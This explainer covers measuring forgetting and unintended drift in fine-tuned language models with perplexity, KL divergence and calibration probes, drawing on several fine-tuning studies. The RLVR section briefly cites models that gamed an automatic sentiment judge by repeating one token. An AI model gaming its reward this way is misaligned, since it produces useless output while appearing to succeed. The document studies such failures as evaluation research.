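# Detecting forgetting and unintended drift in fine-tuned language models with perplexity and calibration probes

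## What fine-tuning can damage and what the two probes measure

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples, to make it better at one job or change how it responds. The training adjusts weights (the numbers inside the network) that the model's other abilities also depend on, so even a successful run can unintentionally weaken those abilities. Two measurements that take little compute can warn of this. Perplexity measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text from outside the fine-tuning data, and calibration measures whether its confidence in its answers still matches how often they are right.

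Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) give an example of this damage in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained three open-weight chat models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from a written description, using 40,000 English descriptions. On English descriptions held back from training, the average error fell from 35.3 to 16.4. The prompt also told the models to reply in the user's language and to point out any input unrelated to food. After training, the rate at which they recognised non-food input fell from 98.8% to 22.6%. For example, a tuned model would estimate carbohydrates for "Hello, world!". On non-English descriptions, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%, even though the error in the nutrient estimates also fell, from 85.6 to 59.6. A team that tracked only the estimation error would have seen an improvement on these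 descriptions and missed that the models were replying in the wrong language.

These percentages come from a crude check, a script that looked for stock English phrases such as "contributes about". The low scores after training are fairly reliable because those replies did contain the English phrases, but the high scores before training are less reliable because an English reply in other words would have passed.

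### The stages of training

Pretraining produces a base model by teaching a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on example prompts with model answers. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many kinds of request, which turns a base model into one that follows instructions. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the answer that people or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that a scoring rule grades highly. Any of these later stages can update every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices. At any stage, a fair test compares the tuned model with its reference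 model, the exact model from which the run started. For the meal estimators, that was an instruction-tuned model, but in other projects it is a base model.

Studies disagree on whether LoRA, which trains relatively few parameters, preserves general ability better than full fine-tuning. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), a paper on tuning models with industrial technical reports, summarises earlier work as showing that LoRA tends to learn the target task less well but preserve more of the model's other abilities. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on general web text and then tuned it on mathematical text. They found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more.

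The data matter at least as much as the method. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned two base models on a series of datasets using the same LoRA recipe, and tested them on competition mathematics (MATH) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). Each of the three datasets below supplied 4,000 training examples.

| Model and fine-tuning data | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
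|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 39.3 | 56.1 | 63.8 |
| after sorting contract clauses | 3.6 | 22.0 | 28.8 |
| after sorting requests to a voice assistant | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| after reading questions with arithmetic (DROP) | 33.4 | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 19.9 | 36.6 | 47.6 |
| after sorting contract clauses | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| after sorting requests to a voice assistant | 0.0 | 12.2 | 1.2 |
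| after reading questions with arithmetic (DROP) | 0.0 | 13.4 | 25.4 |

After fine-tuning on DROP, the Qwen model lost a few points and the Llama model lost all of its mathematical ability. The measured forgetting also depends on the test. After fine-tuning on the contract clauses, Qwen's score on the multiple-choice science test ARC-Challenge rose from 51.4 to 53.8, while its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 71.8 to 55.0. *Industrial-Instruction* concludes that nobody can predict the degree of forgetting from the training method alone, and that a team has to measure it.

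Tuned models do not usually collapse like this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 widely used models with the models they were tuned from on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning improved mathematics but caused low to moderate forgetting, which was worst on questions about culture and general knowledge. Researchers disagree on whether reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Tang, Hua and colleagues cite evidence that it does, but Harmon and colleagues did not separate the two methods because the reasoning models they studied behaved so similarly.

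### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on seventeen sums involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on seventeen sums involving the number two. After a single round on the twos, it could no longer do the ones. They called this catastrophic interference, though it is now more often called catastrophic forgetting. Roger Ratcliff reported the same effect in other networks and tasks in 1990, and French's review *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (1999) notes that the two papers are generally credited with bringing the problem to the field's attention. According to *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a conference paper of the early 1990s, Hetherington proposed reducing the effect by first training the network on a large body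 of similar items. Pretraining does this on an enormous scale, but the problem remains. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually. Marek and colleagues trained a transformer of two million parameters to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1000, one task after another, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one.

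Mixing in examples of the old tasks, generated by the model itself, eliminated the forgetting. The ordinary fine-tuning objective doesn't reward the network for keeping its old answers, so they survive only where the new data happen not to disturb them. Limited capacity can also cause forgetting. Marek and colleagues found that a small model with very long pretraining, close to the limit of what its weights can store, could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English, even when a penalty discouraged forgetting.

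### Lost knowledge, lost access and intended change

If a fine-tuned model gets a history question wrong that it used to answer correctly, it may have lost the knowledge, meaning the fact is no longer in the weights, or only lost access to it, meaning the fact is still there but the same prompt no longer brings it out. Harmon and colleagues describe a programming model that, when asked who was president of the United States, would respond and then continue into code, often with answers embedded in it, which made the true answer hard to extract. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

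Both count as forgetting, because in both cases the tuned model no longer does something the reference model did. An intended change of style shouldn't be counted as forgetting. If the developers wanted terse answers in a fixed format, the tuned model will assign ordinary prose a lower probability than before and score worse on any test that rewards it, even though nothing is wrong. Measuring the model can't show whether a change was intended, because that depends on the purpose of the run. Marek and colleagues define forgetting as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which includes harmless changes. "Drift" is a better word for that wider class, at least on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect.

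*Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it still has but can't access. The researchers instruction-tuned Llama 2 base models for ten epochs (passes through the data), then briefly trained each tuned model on web text resembling the original pretraining data, to restore its familiarity with plain text without teaching it much that was new. After this restoration, models from the early epochs matched or beat the original on MMLU and ARC, so instruction tuning had not erased their knowledge. Models from the late epochs stayed clearly below the original. The paper calls the early stage pseudo forgetting and the late stage actual forgetting. Perplexity on held-out web text rose throughout both stages of instruction tuning.

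The contract-clause model provides a second, weaker piece of evidence for lost access. Tang, Wang and colleagues left its tuned weights unchanged and attached a corrective network about 0.13% of the model's size, which raised the MATH score from 3.6 to 39.4, level with the reference model. A network that small can hardly contain the mathematical ability by itself, so most of the ability had probably survived. But the correction was produced using training problems from MATH, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Programming also recovered only partly, with HumanEval rising from 22.0 to 34.8, compared with an original score of 56.1.

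It is unclear whether the meal estimators lost their French or Spanish. When Tang, Hua and colleagues gave the tuned models a second attempt, with the models' own first answer in the prompt, the models did no better, and 1.3% of replies came in the user's language. This rules out one easy way of recovering the behaviour, but showing that the models had lost either language would take tests built for the purpose.

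### Loss, perplexity, KL divergence and calibration

At each position in a text, a language model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the tokens that could come next. Its loss on a text of $N$ tokens is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

If the reference model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is the average of these, 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A lower loss is better.

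Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

The perplexity in this example is 4, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. If fine-tuning halves the probability of the middle token, from 0.25 to 0.125, the loss rises to 1.62 and the perplexity to about 5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by equal factors. An increase of 0.05 nats, for example, raises perplexity by about 5% from any starting point. For a forgetting probe, both the reference model and the tuned model score a fixed set of documents kept out of the fine-tuning data.

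Perplexity depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole of the two predictions. With $p$ for the reference model's distribution over the next token and $q$ for the tuned model's,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Say the reference model gives three candidates 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the tuned model gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and the first candidate is the one that appears in the text. The loss on that token has not moved, yet the divergence is 0.37 nats. KL divergence therefore picks up changes that perplexity misses, but it has no sense of better or worse: a model that improved would also diverge. The two measurements meet on text that the reference model generated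 itself. There, as a derivation by Marek and colleagues implies, the expected rise in total loss on a sequence equals the KL divergence between the two models over whole sequences.

Calibration concerns answers instead of running text. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence $c$, a share $c$ is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

A model's confidence may be the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, or a figure it states in its output. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right at the same confidence after fine-tuning, it has become overconfident by 15 percentage points. Overconfidence can also arise when accuracy stays the same but confidence rises. Several metrics condense such gaps into one number. Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a model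 that is right half the time and always 50% confident is perfectly calibrated.

### Why use them, and the question they raise

Both probes are attractive because they take little time and compute. The usual way to look for forgetting is to run benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, which can be slow. *Industrial-Instruction* uses all 14,042 questions of MMLU, and Harmon and colleagues had their models reason in writing before each answer, with up to 32,000 tokens allowed. Measuring perplexity takes one pass of the model over a fixed text, with no questions to write, answers to mark or text to generate. Calibration needs questions with known answers, but on multiple-choice questions the confidence comes from the same kind of single pass. A team can therefore take both measurements at every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) and stop a run early if it is going wrong.

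Measuring perplexity and calibration is much easier than telling when a change in either means that a model has lost general ability. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, perplexity on web text rose in the early epochs, when the knowledge was intact and a little retraining brought it back, and kept rising in the late epochs, when some of the knowledge was gone. An alarm based on perplexity alone would have gone off in both periods.

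## Measuring perplexity: the text, the scoring model and the computation

Before interpreting a rise in perplexity, a team has to be sure that it comes from the fine-tuning and not from a difference in how perplexity was measured before and after. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example in which GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of either 19.44 or 16.44 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, depending on how the script cuts the text into pieces. The difference is 0.17 nats per token, although the model is the same.

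The reference model and the tuned model therefore have to score the same text with the same script. Most technical choices have more than one acceptable option, as long as both models use the same one. The choice of text matters more because it determines what kind of forgetting the probe can detect.

### Pretraining text, public text and recent text

The most direct probe text is a sample of the reference model's pretraining data that the developers kept out of training. If a base model's loss on this text rises, the model has become worse at the task it was built for. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting this way in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on 12 domains, including emails, legal documents and program code. The loss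 on pretraining text rose steadily during ordinary fine-tuning. When 1% of the fine-tuning mixture came from the pretraining data, the rise almost disappeared.

A team that mixes old data into its fine-tuning run should take some of its probe text from other sources. Otherwise the probe covers only the kind of text the model has just been trained on, and forgetting on other kinds could go unnoticed.

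Few teams have the original pretraining data, because the developers of most open-weight models don't release it. The usual substitutes are C4 and FineWeb, two public collections of filtered web pages. They resemble the data most models were trained on, though the mixture and cleaning will differ. The reference model may also have been trained on some of the same pages. A before-and-after comparison is still valid, since the tuned model builds on that same training, but part of any rise in perplexity may come from losing memorised wording rather than general language ability.

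Neither model can have memorised text published after the reference model's training cutoff, provided the fine-tuning data don't contain it. The loss on such text therefore depends on how well each model predicts unfamiliar writing, which makes it a weak test of whether the fine-tuned model retains older facts. Recent text also contains names and events absent from both models' training data, which raises the loss of both. Scoring both old and recent pages is more informative than using either alone, because a rise in loss only on the old pages suggests that the model has lost stored detail, while a rise on both suggests a broader change.

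### Text generated by the reference model

A language model can also generate its own probe text. The team gives a base model the start-of-text token, which marks the beginning of a document, and samples at temperature 1, so each token is drawn with the probability the model assigns it. An instruction-tuned model is harder to sample from. Its training loss usually covered only the assistant's side of each conversation, so it may be unable to generate realistic user prompts, and nobody knows which prompts would cover everything it learned in pretraining.

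Marek and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start-of-text token, which began each document during its pretraining. The model then generated ordinary documents instead of chat responses. The first three were the opening of a paper on a randomised controlled trial, a piece on the history of the Cinderella story, and some Python code. These samples look like pretraining data, but the model may not produce each kind of document in the original proportions.

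Text generated by the reference model makes a sensitive probe. The expected rise in total loss on it equals a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the tuned model can beat the reference model's score only by chance. However, a small sample can miss rare kinds of text. If the reference model writes a Greek document once in ten thousand samples, a probe set of a few hundred documents will probably contain no Greek.

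Marek and colleagues used such samples to prevent forgetting rather than detect it, but one of their results is relevant to choosing probe text. They tuned the same Llama model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, and measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on the question sets MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Plain fine-tuning improved the model's predictions of Verilog but lowered its accuracy on the questions.

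They then added a second training objective, computed either on the model's own samples or on pretraining data from another model, OLMo 3, which stood in for Llama's unpublished data. Keeping the KL divergence from the reference model small prevented almost all of the forgetting with either kind of text. Ordinary next-token prediction on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than training without a second objective. The researchers suggest that it forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution of text in addition to Verilog.

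If they are right, the extra training presumably lowered the model's loss on OLMo-like text while its general knowledge got worse. A team using that text as its probe would have recorded an improvement. Loss on a public substitute can fall because the tuned model has become more fitted to that particular text, so a flat or falling loss there is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Measuring the KL divergence on the same text takes little extra computation and would show that the model had changed. The Verilog experiment is a single case, and the paper's only one with a model of this size.

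### Keeping results by domain and language

A single average over all the probe text can hide large differences between domains. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a public suite of 546 domains from 16 sources, including C4, academic papers grouped by field, the 100 busiest forums on Reddit and 100 programming languages. One of the paper's models, pretrained on C4 alone, had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another, although the two collections overlap. The second contained large amounts of LaTeX, the code that scientists use to typeset papers, and C4's filters had probably removed nearly all such text from the model's training data.

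Fine-tuning can open similar gaps. Suppose a probe set has ten domains of equal size, and fine-tuning raises the loss on Greek text by 0.5 nats without changing the other nine. The overall loss rises by 0.05 nats, the same as if the loss had risen by 0.05 nats in every domain. Averaging the domains' perplexities has the opposite problem, because a single domain with a perplexity of 391,171 dominates the average. It is safest to record the change in loss for each domain separately. Each domain then needs enough text to keep random error down; Magnusson and colleagues aimed for 100,000 tokens per domain and a million per source.

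Their suite covers only English and program code. The meal estimators that stopped answering in the user's language show why this may not be enough. A team with French or Greek users has to add text in those languages, and it should compare each language's score only with earlier scores for the same language. Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but scores still aren't comparable across languages because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Greek letter and three for most Chinese characters.

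Domain labels can also mislead. Magnusson and colleagues included posts from fringe social networks to study how well models fit toxic language, but found that perplexity varied mostly with document length. Short posts from Gab had high perplexity because they gave the model little context, while long threads from 4chan had lower perplexity.

### Context length, windows and document boundaries

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, so the script has to split longer documents. The simplest method is to use separate blocks, but the model then predicts the opening of each block with almost no context, which *Train Short, Test Long* calls the "early token curse". The alternative is a sliding window that moves forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride. In each window, the script scores only the tokens that the previous window didn't reach and uses the earlier ones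 as context.

*Shortformer* (2020) gives the arithmetic. With a window of $L$ tokens and a stride of $S$, the shortest context after the first window is

$$L - S + 1$$

tokens, so separate blocks are the special case in which the stride equals the window. GPT-2's window is 1,024 tokens. A stride of 1,024 produced the perplexity of 19.44, and a stride of 512, which guarantees roughly half a window of context, produced 16.44.

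Smaller strides take more computation. *Train Short, Test Long* (2021) illustrates this with a model that has a window of four words and scores an eight-word text in two passes using separate blocks, or five using a stride of one. Most scripts use a stride between these extremes. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025), a study of how confidently models complete program code, uses a window of 2,048 tokens and a stride of 512, and leaves the first 512 tokens unscored so that every scored token has some context. It also describes a method that uses separate blocks and scores only the second half of each.

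A longer context gives a lower perplexity but not necessarily a better test for forgetting. *Adding Recurrence to Pretrained Transformers for Improved Efficiency and Context Size* (2020) points out that a score taken with the fullest possible context may be a poor guide to how a model performs with a short one. If the deployed model will mostly answer brief questions, a probe that always supplies a thousand tokens of context could miss damage that users would notice. If it will read long contracts, a probe made of short paragraphs could miss damage that appears only with long contexts. Recording the loss by position in the document covers both cases and needs no extra passes.

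The team also has to choose how to handle the boundaries between documents. Hugging Face's example joins all the articles into one long sequence, so the start of each article has the end of an unrelated one as its context. Magnusson and colleagues score each document by itself and split long ones into separate blocks. This helps in a forgetting probe because each document keeps its own score, so the team can read the documents whose scores changed most.

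### The start token and the chat template

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes the evaluation library lm-eval, allows either an empty context or the start-of-text token before the first word of a document. Some tokenizers add this token automatically, so a script that also adds it will produce two.

The choice affects more than the first prediction. In their small pretraining experiments, Marek and colleagues began every text with a marker for the collection it came from, such as the English or the Spanish data. They explain that with an ordinary start token, the model would have no information about which kind of text follows, so the measured loss would rise even if the model had forgotten nothing. A model tuned on Spanish is likely to predict Spanish after a bare start token. It will then assign low probability to the opening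 words of an English page, but after a sentence or so it may predict the rest as well as it did before tuning.

Real models rarely have such markers, so this effect will be part of almost any perplexity measurement. Loss by position also helps identify it. A rise in loss that fades after the first few dozen tokens suggests that fine-tuning has changed the model's predictions about the type of document, while a rise that persists to the end of long documents needs another explanation. The two would be hard to tell apart on a probe set of very short texts.

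In use, chat models always receive text in a template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Web pages and books had no such markers in pretraining, so the main measurement should use plain text without a template. That measurement alone can miss a change that appears only in conversation, so a second one can use a fixed set of questions and answers that the reference model generated before the fine-tuning. The script places them in the template and scores only the answer tokens, because the model was probably never trained to predict the user's words.

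*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* describes how to score an answer by running the model once on the question and answer together, then adding up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given everything before it. Tokenizing the question and answer separately can produce different tokens from tokenizing them together, especially around a space, so lm-eval moves any trailing space from the prompt to the start of the answer. If the fine-tuning introduced a new template or new standing instructions, the team can score both the original and fine-tuned models with the old and new wording, which separates the effect of the wording from the effect of the new weights.

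### Numerical precision and overlap with the training data

Modern models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by keeping only two or three significant digits. Between 2 and 4, its values are about 0.016 apart, which is coarse when the change of interest may be 0.05. Bethune and colleagues ran most of their computation in bfloat16 but used 32-bit numbers for the normalisation layers and for the softmax steps in attention, which turn raw scores into proportions that add up to 1. A perplexity script should also use 32-bit numbers for the final probabilities and the running total of the loss.

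Both models also need to run at the same numerical precision. Teams often compress a tuned model to 8 or 4 bits per weight before deploying it. Comparing the compressed model with an uncompressed reference mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of compression.

Overlap between the probe text and the fine-tuning data is more dangerous than rounding, because it makes the result look better than it is. The tuned model will predict a document well if it has just trained on it, and the low loss can cancel out a rise elsewhere. To prevent this kind of leak in pretraining, Magnusson and colleagues removed every training document that shared a whole paragraph with the test text. They counted only paragraphs of at least 13 words or symbols, since shorter ones could match by accident. They didn't attempt this for program code, where short lines often recur. For fine-tuning, it is easier to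 delete the matching documents from the probe set than from the training data. Exact matching will still miss translations and paraphrases.

### A worked example

Take a probe text of 1,000 tokens that occupies 4,500 bytes. The reference model's total loss on it is 2,300 nats and the tuned model's is 2,350. The loss per token and the perplexity follow from the formulas given earlier. Bits per byte divides the total loss by the number of bytes, and by $\ln 2$ to turn nats into bits:

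$$\mathrm{BPB} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}$$

| | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss (nats) | 2,300 | 2,350 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Perplexity | 9.97 | 10.49 |
| Bits per byte | 0.737 | 0.753 |

Perplexity has risen by about 5% and bits per byte by about 2%, but both figures describe the same change. A percentage threshold is therefore meaningless without the name of the measure.

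Perplexity per token is enough when the two models share a tokenizer, as a reference model and its tuned version normally do. Bits per byte is needed when the tokenizers differ, for example because the team added words to the vocabulary or is comparing models from different developers. Suppose another tokenizer splits the same text into 1,250 tokens and the total loss is still 2,300 nats. The loss per token falls to 1.84 and the perplexity to 6.30, so the model appears far better, but bits per byte stays at 0.737. The lm-eval library reports bits per byte as well as perplexity per word and per byte, which also don't depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.

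With more than one document, the script should add up the losses over all tokens and then divide by the total number of tokens. Say the 1,000 tokens come from a document of 900 tokens with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and a document of 100 tokens with a loss of 5.0. The total is 2,300 nats and the perplexity is 9.97, as before. Averaging the two documents' perplexities would give 78. Windows of unequal length also need weighting, and Hugging Face's code weights each window by the number of tokens scored in it.

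Saving the loss of every token along with the total is useful because a team can then calculate separate figures for names, numbers or punctuation without running the models again. In one analysis by Magnusson and colleagues, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss because those tokens occur so often. A change in how a model handles commas and common words can therefore affect perplexity more than forgetting many rare facts does.

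### Scoring the tuned model's own writing

People also use "external perplexity" for the reverse measurement, in which the tuned model writes the text and an outside model scores it. If the tuned model writes $M$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$ in answer to a prompt $x$, and $r$ is the outside model's distribution, the result is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{ext}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \ln r(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

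Scoring the tuned model's own answers with an outside model can catch faults that fixed text conceals. When a model scores a fixed document, it predicts each token from the document's correct preceding words, never from its own mistakes. Suppose a tuned model writes normal answers half the time and gibberish the other half. On a normal text of 1,000 tokens, its total loss would rise by only $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, because once a text has begun normally, the model continues it as it did before tuning. That is less than 0.001 nats per token, too little for any sensible threshold to detect. Scoring a few dozen of the tuned model's answers with an outside model would immediately reveal the gibberish.

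Repetition is harder to judge because repetitive text scores well. After a phrase has appeared several times, almost any language model will give it a high probability of appearing again. If the outside model gives each token in a loop a probability of 0.98, the perplexity is 1.02, far lower than that of good prose. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, mention an extreme case from earlier work, in which models rewarded by an automatic sentiment judge learned to generate the same token over and over. An unusually low external perplexity is therefore a warning sign, just like an unusually high one, and a direct count of repeated phrases is also useful.

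The score also doesn't measure whether the text is appropriate. An outside model would probably have given the meal estimators' English replies to French users excellent scores, while a model that had seen little Verilog might score correct Verilog poorly. A scoring model tends to give better scores to text that resembles its own training data. For these reasons, the absolute score means little. The useful comparison is between the reference model's and the tuned model's answers to the same prompts, with the same temperature, length limit and outside scoring model.

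### Language drift under reinforcement learning

Odd language has become a practical concern in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. The model usually reasons in writing before it answers, but the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow that reasoning. Sullivan and Koller studied when this makes the reasoning drift from normal language. In one of their examples, a trained model working on a problem about a pet confuses the price of the dog with the price of grooming it. An outside model scoring such a passage word by word might give it ordinary scores.

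They define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output. Nobody can calculate the distribution of human language, so they tested whether other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then read the shortened reasoning, without the question, and guessed the trained model's final answer. Each guess was scored on whether it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

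Sullivan and Koller started with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, once with RLVR and once with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, and repeated every run with five random seeds. In the table, a negative difference means the readers found the RLVR reasoning harder to follow.

| Base model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, matched accuracy |
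|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller explain the contrast by how much each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen's first answer was already right on 41% of the problems, but it then invented further questions, and the scoring script counted only the last answer it found. Learning to stop accounts for around two-thirds of Qwen's gain. Llama and Gemma could initially solve hardly any of the problems, so they had to discover new ways of reasoning, and their language changed as they did. Models from different Llama or Gemma runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction.

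The explanation is plausible but rests on three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The comparison may also favour supervised fine-tuning, because those runs trained models to imitate GSM8K's written solutions, and the models used as readers may have been trained on text in that style.

The paper also proves that RLVR allows unlimited drift, because a model can change its reasoning in any way without losing reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits the model to a fixed set of texts, which limits drift. This result concerns what each method permits, so a particular supervised run can still drift further than a particular RLVR run. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach, and conclude from this that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. That conclusion is less secure,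 because the model with the highest possible reward assigns all its probability to a single answer. This alone makes it infinitely far from human language by their definition, even if its reasoning is in perfect English. They acknowledge that the divergence can lie entirely in the answers, but still count it as language drift.

Evidence is mixed on whether making a model reason in one language lowers its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese, who found that discouraging the switching made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped reasoning in the required language altogether when it was rewarded only for correct answers. An extra reward for using that language brought it back with no loss of accuracy.

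Perplexity on fixed text is closer to Sullivan and Koller's definition of drift than their own test is. Under that definition, the difference in drift between two models equals the difference in their total loss on human-written reasoning for the same prompts, because the entropy of human language is the same for both. A team could estimate this difference with solutions written by people, as long as neither model had trained on them. The team would still need to read or score what the models write, since a model can keep a low loss on human solutions and still often produce something else.

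## Measuring calibration before and after fine-tuning

A calibration probe needs the model's confidence in each answer and a judgment of whether that answer was right. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that most benchmarks already provide both. They found no calibration results in the technical reports of nine recent models, from GPT-5.5 to OLMo 3, so teams will usually have to measure the reference model's calibration themselves.

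A model's confidence can be measured in four ways: the probability it assigns to its answer, the probability it assigns to "true" when evaluating that answer, the agreement among several sampled answers, or a confidence score it generates as text. These methods can give different results for the same model, so the measurements before and after fine-tuning have to use the same method.

### The probability of an answer

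On a multiple-choice question, the script runs the model once and takes its raw scores $z$ for the tokens that name the options, usually A to D. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 over the set of options $O$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j \in O} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these is the confidence. The method needs access to the model's token scores.

The conversion can hide a failure. If a tuned model now begins its replies with "The", the four answer letters may have a combined probability of 2% instead of 95%, but the formula will still produce a normal-looking confidence. Recording the letters' combined probability before the conversion reveals the problem.

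Option probabilities suit base models better than chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their free text was hard to interpret, so researchers ranked the options by probability instead. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that in instruction-tuned models, the first token's probabilities poorly predict the answer the model then writes. If fine-tuning turns a base model into a chat model, some of the apparent change in calibration may come from this mismatch between probabilities and written answers. Comparing the most probable option letter with the written answer on a sample of questions, before and after fine-tuning, shows how often they differ.

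Scoring written answers requires a parser, which can fail if fine-tuning changes the answer format. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B answered multiple-choice questions in the form "Answer: C" before fine-tuning, but afterwards wrote a lowercase "c." followed by the text of the option. A control model, tuned with shuffled confidence targets, mostly wrote long explanations, and the script could extract an answer from only 66 of 498 replies. The researchers used a different parser for each format. With only the original parser, the change in format would have looked like a collapse in accuracy.

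For short answers in free text, the usual confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens, which removes the penalty on longer answers:

$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)^{1/n}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6.

A model's measured confidence depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five instruction-tuned models on four sets of questions, then measured the probability of each answer in different contexts. The mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a guess and a probability. The wording of the instruction accounted for most of the effect on their comparisons. The original and fine-tuned models therefore need the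 same prompt, preferably the one the deployed model will receive.

Each model also has to be scored on its own answers. When the prompt asked for a guess, the model's confidence was 0.187 higher for answers it had generated under that prompt than for answers it had generated under another instruction. Scoring the tuned model on the reference model's old answers could similarly make it look less confident, because it didn't generate them.

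Measured calibration also depends on the rule for marking answers. When Kim and Kang required an exact match instead of accepting any answer that contained the correct one, accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write "It was Paris" instead of "Paris", an exact-match rule will count its right answers as wrong and make the model look overconfident.

### Self-assessment, agreement and stated confidence

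The second method, P(True), puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of "true". This needs a second pass and access to token probabilities, but it works for free text. Narrow fine-tuning can leave a model unable to respond to such a question. The meal estimators that answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate count might do the same here, giving little probability to either "true" or "false". A tuned model might also favour "true" for everything. Including some deliberately wrong answers shows whether the probability still depends on the answer's content.

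Measuring confidence by agreement among samples requires no access to probabilities. The model answers the same question several times at a fixed temperature, and the confidence is the share of samples that match the answer under test. This takes more compute, and *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that its precision depends on the number of samples. With five samples, the only possible shares are multiples of 0.2. The script also has to recognise when two answers are equivalent. If a tuned model sometimes adds units to its numbers, "42" and "42 grams" will count as disagreement unless the matching rule allows for it.

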